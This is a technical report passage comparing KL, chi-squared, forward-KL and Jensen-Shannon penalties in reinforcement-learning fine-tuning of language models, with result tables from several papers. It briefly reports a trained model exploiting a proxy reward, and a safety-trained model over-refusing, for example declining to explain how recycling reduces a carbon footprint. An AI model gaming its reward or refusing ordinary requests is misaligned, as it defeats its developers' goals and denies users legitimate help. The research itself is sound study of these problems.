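| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.6 | −11.73 ± 0.19 | −11.17 ± 0.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | −47.6 ± 0.6 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.86 ± 0.17 | 9.17 ± 0.11 |

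These are median true rewards with standard deviations over seeds. In the simulated tasks, the penalties compare how often each policy visits a state and takes an action there.

The choice between the KL and chi-squared penalties made little difference to the typical result. Chi-squared scored 0.13 points higher, about half the standard deviation of the KL runs, whereas removing the penalty lowered the score by more than 7 points. The chi-squared runs were more consistent. If the results were normally distributed with the same spread under both penalties, five seeds each would produce a difference in spread this large about 2% of the time.

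Chi-squared has a clearer advantage on the simulated tasks, although KL did better on the pandemic task when the penalties compared only the states visited (−10.24 against −10.68). The choice of what to compare can also matter more than the choice of divergence. On insulin dosing, penalties on the actions alone gave −73.4 under KL and −74.8 under chi-squared, both slightly worse than the reference policy. Including the states visited improved both results by about 25, while switching divergence changed the result by little more than 1.

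Laidlaw and colleagues couldn't calculate the density ratios they needed to penalize state visits, so they trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's and used its output as an estimate of the ratio's logarithm. They alternated between updating this network and updating the policy. The language-model test didn't need a second network, because the ratio can be calculated from the model's own probabilities.

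The design of the comparison limits what developers can conclude from it. Laidlaw and colleagues picked each penalty's best strength using the true reward, which developers don't have. The larger reward model is also only a better proxy, and they didn't train a language model on it directly because they found that enough optimization could exploit it too.

### Loss of variety in reasoning training

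A model can also deteriorate by giving less varied answers, even if its reward is accurate. In reasoning training, a program usually checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. Researchers measure variety with Pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Training often raises accuracy on a single attempt while lowering Pass@$k$ for large $k$, because the model stops solving some problems it used to solve occasionally.

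Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, blame this partly on the KL penalty and propose forward KL or Jensen-Shannon instead. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to write database queries on the Bird dataset. They tested it on Bird, on another query dataset, Spider, and on mathematics problems, which were not part of this training. The first four columns below give the percentage of problems solved, and the last averages Pass@$k$ over six mathematics tests, with $k$ between 8 and 64.

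| Method | Bird, one attempt | Bird, Pass@16 | Spider, one attempt | Spider, Pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

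DAPO is a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty. Forward KL and KL perform almost identically on Bird but differ on Spider and mathematics, so the new methods mainly help preserve skills outside the training data. None of the methods keeps the original Pass@16 on either query dataset.

In mathematics training, the results depended on the model. With Llama, the average Pass@$k$ fell from 55.1 to 49.6 under KL, but only to 54.4 under forward KL. With Qwen2.5-Math, a 7-billion-parameter model, it rose under every method, reaching 68.0 under KL and 70.4 under forward KL. This 2.4-point difference is fragile because it comes entirely from five extra problems solved on two 30-problem competition exams. On the other five tests in the average, the gains and losses cancel.

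### Changing the penalty or rehearsing old answers

The new methods differ from the KL baseline both in the divergence they use and in where they apply rewards and penalties. Before training, Li and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of the 8,958 Bird problems and set aside the 2,248 problems that the model solved at least six times. On these mastered problems, the new methods give no reward and apply the divergence penalty to correct answers stored before training. On the other problems, they use reward only. The KL baseline applies both reward and penalty to every problem, using the model's current answers.

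Under forward KL, the stored-answer loss is $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ plus a constant, so minimising it is ordinary supervised training on the stored answers. Li and colleagues compare it to experience replay, in which a model is trained again on old examples so that it doesn't forget them. The experiment therefore changes the divergence, the problems it applies to and the source of the answers all at once.

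Some of their other runs help to separate these changes. Differentiating the loss shows that it pushes up a stored answer's log-probability with a force of $-\eta\, t f'(t)$, where $\eta$ is the weight on the divergence and $t$ is the answer's density ratio. The table gives this force when the answer has become half as likely as before training. The values are new calculations from the published formulas, scaled so that the force for forward KL is 1. The parameter $\alpha$ indexes the power family, which runs from KL at $\alpha = 0$ to forward KL at $\alpha = 1$.

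| Divergence | $\eta$ | Force at $t = \tfrac12$ | Bird, Pass@16 | Spider, Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.01 | 0.10 | 68.1 | 80.8 |
| $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0.01 | 0.37 | 69.1 | 80.1 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.01 | 0.41 | 69.8 | 82.5 |
| $\alpha = 0.8$ | 0.01 | 0.46 | 70.4 | 83.6 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.05 | 0.51 | 70.9 | 83.8 |
| Forward KL | 0.01 | 1.00 | 71.6 | 85.7 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.2 | 2.03 | 72.4 | 84.1 |

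Pass@16 on Bird rises with the force in every row, regardless of the divergence, and the Spider scores follow nearly the same order. Li and colleagues attribute the rise with $\alpha$ to forward KL's better coverage. The strength of rehearsal explains it at least as well, and also explains why a larger $\eta$ helps under Jensen-Shannon. The evidence is only suggestive, because there are only seven runs and the order of the forces changes somewhat at other density ratios.

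The penalty in the top row is so weak that the row mainly shows the effect of training on the harder problems alone. This raises Pass@16 on Spider from DAPO's 76.7 to 80.8, more than half of the improvement that Jensen-Shannon achieves at $\eta = 0.2$.

The most useful control would apply KL to the stored answers. The closest available run is $\alpha = 0.2$, whose force almost matches KL's after removing the constant in KL's slope. It scored 57.9 on mathematics, against 48.5 for KL with the original design and 61.0 for forward KL. So about three quarters of the difference between KL and forward KL on mathematics appeared with a divergence still close to KL. But on Spider, the same run did no better than the KL baseline.

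Changing the stored answers also had a large effect. Li and colleagues kept the Jensen-Shannon divergence and stored eight answers to each of the 692 problems that the model always solved, which raised Pass@16 on Spider from 84.1 to 87.2. Using every problem for both rewards and rehearsal raised it to 90.3, and raised Pass@16 on Bird to 76.6, above its value before training. But single-attempt accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4, lower than with GRPO.

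### Why the exact optimum doesn't lose variety

With right-or-wrong rewards, all correct answers to a problem have the same reward, so the optimality condition gives them the same density ratio for every strictly convex $f$. If a model used one correct method three times as often as another before fine-tuning, the optimal policy still does. Li and colleagues write that KL in theory drives a policy towards a single high-probability solution. That can happen when a limited model has to fit a complicated target, but it is not true of the optimal policy with these rewards.

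The choice of divergence then affects only how far the success rate rises. For a single problem, changing $f$ has the same effect as changing $\beta$. For example, a problem with a success rate of 10% reaches 90% under KL at $\beta = 0.23$, and under chi-squared or forward KL at $\beta = 0.11$. The three optimal policies are identical for this problem but differ for easier or harder problems at the same settings.

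| Success rate before training | Chi-squared | KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 45% | 89% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

Forward KL allows the largest gains on hard problems because it penalizes making a rare answer common the least. The success rate doesn't fall on any training problem under any of these penalties, so Pass@$k$ can't fall on those problems either. Training also changes the model's answers to other problems, but the optimality condition doesn't determine how.

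GRPO has a similar optimum. Haldar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited samples and no clipping, repeated GRPO steps with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiply the reference policy by $e^{a/\beta}$, where $a$ is the reward after subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For right-or-wrong rewards, the values of $a$ for correct and incorrect answers differ by at least 2. At the penalty strength of 0.01 that Li and colleagues used, the odds of a correct answer would therefore rise by a factor of at least $e^{200}$. This makes the penalty far too weak to matter much at the optimum, whichever direction of the KL divergence is used. Li and colleagues also tried stronger KL penalties, but above 0.02 the model learned less than with DAPO.

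Training can nevertheless make a model lose variety before it reaches the optimum. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. The simplest policy-gradient algorithm gives each option a separate adjustable score, and each step changes that score in proportion to the option's current probability times its reward advantage. Both methods have the same advantage, but A's score grows faster because A is more common. By the time the model is right 98% to 99% of the time, it uses A about 94% of the time and B about 5%. The exact optimum would preserve their original 3-to-1 ratio, with A at 75% and B at 25%.

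Another experiment by Li and colleagues fits this account. They built a model that wrote database queries in five styles, trained it further, and counted the styles in 32 answers to each problem. After GRPO with a KL penalty, most answers were in a single style, while forward KL kept much more of the mixture. A penalty of 0.01 would offset less than a fifth of the drift between A and B at the point just described. Rehearsing stored answers works against the drift throughout training if they include both methods.

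### Divergences between good and bad responses

f-GRPO uses a divergence to separate above-average responses from below-average ones, not to penalize departure from the reference policy. Haldar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems, using right-or-wrong rewards. They compared f-GRPO under six divergences with GRPO on five tests, sampling 16 answers to each problem.

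On LIMR, one of the three training sets, the smaller model's average accuracy rose from 16.5% to 37.4% with GRPO and to between 37.5% and 38.6% with f-GRPO. Haldar and colleagues' summary score makes these differences look larger because it rescales each test's results to run from 0 to 100. On this scale, f-GRPO with the Hellinger divergence scores 81 and GRPO scores 74, but GRPO would be ahead without one competition exam, AIME 2025, where Hellinger produced 26 correct answers out of 480 and GRPO produced 15.

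Across both models and all three training sets, f-GRPO had a better average rank than GRPO in 30 of 36 comparisons. No divergence was best in all six settings, but Jensen-Shannon was first or tied for first in four. The published tables give one score per method and no spread across training runs, so the consistency of the small gains is stronger evidence than any single result. f-GRPO also weights responses differently from GRPO, so a gain over GRPO isn't necessarily due to the divergence. The KL version of f-GRPO is a better baseline for judging the divergence, and it did worse than GRPO on both models trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

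The choice of divergence made a larger difference in safety training, which used a learned reward model and examples of compliance and refusal. The robustness score below averages resistance to two sets of attacks, accuracy at recognizing toxic text, and the distance between the model's internal representations of safe and harmful prompts. Haldar and colleagues call $f(t) = -\log t$ "reverse KL", but the table uses this report's name for it.

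| Training data | Model | KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data | 7B | 54 | 81 | 84 |
| Preference data | 1.5B | 47 | 80 | 61 |
| Learned reward | 7B | 36 | 49 | 66 |
| Learned reward | 1.5B | 34 | 35 | 23 |
| Both | 7B | 59 | 86 | 77 |
| Both | 1.5B | 49 | 77 | 59 |

Chi-squared and forward KL far outperformed KL whenever training included preference data. This agrees with the earlier calculation that chi-squared separates good and bad responses more than KL does in this kind of loss. With a learned reward alone, chi-squared was best for the larger model and worst for the smaller one, so the ranking can differ even between models in the same family.

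A model can also score high on robustness by refusing too much. After GRPO training, the smaller model refused to explain how recycling reduces a person's carbon footprint. Haldar and colleagues therefore measured general ability too. The 7-billion-parameter model's average scores were 47 to 49 with preference data and 43 to 46 with f-GRPO, and this loss of general ability should be considered when interpreting the attack results.

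### Training without a reference penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues describe the KL penalty as the industry standard for learning from human feedback. Some recipes for reasoning training have moved away from it. DAPO, which Qiying Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the penalty and relies on clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set factor in one update. For increases, that factor is 1.28. Clipping limits the change in each update but not the total change, so ten increases of that size could make a token almost 12 times as likely.

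When a program can check the answers, dropping the KL penalty seems to do little harm. In Li and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-Math, DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and training with the penalty both averaged 68.0 on Pass@$k$. In the tests with Llama and database queries, the penalty kept somewhat more variety than DAPO on the two query datasets but did worse on mathematics. Rehearsal preserved more variety than either method.

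In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment with a learned reward, the penalty was essential, and training without one reduced true reward from 16.4 to 9.2. Preference data can provide some of the same protection. In Haldar and colleagues' safety tests with the smaller model, GRPO with a learned reward scored 12 for robustness and 21 for general ability. Their hybrid loss, which adds preference comparisons to the learned reward, scored 49 to 77 for robustness and 30 to 33 for general ability, depending on the divergence.
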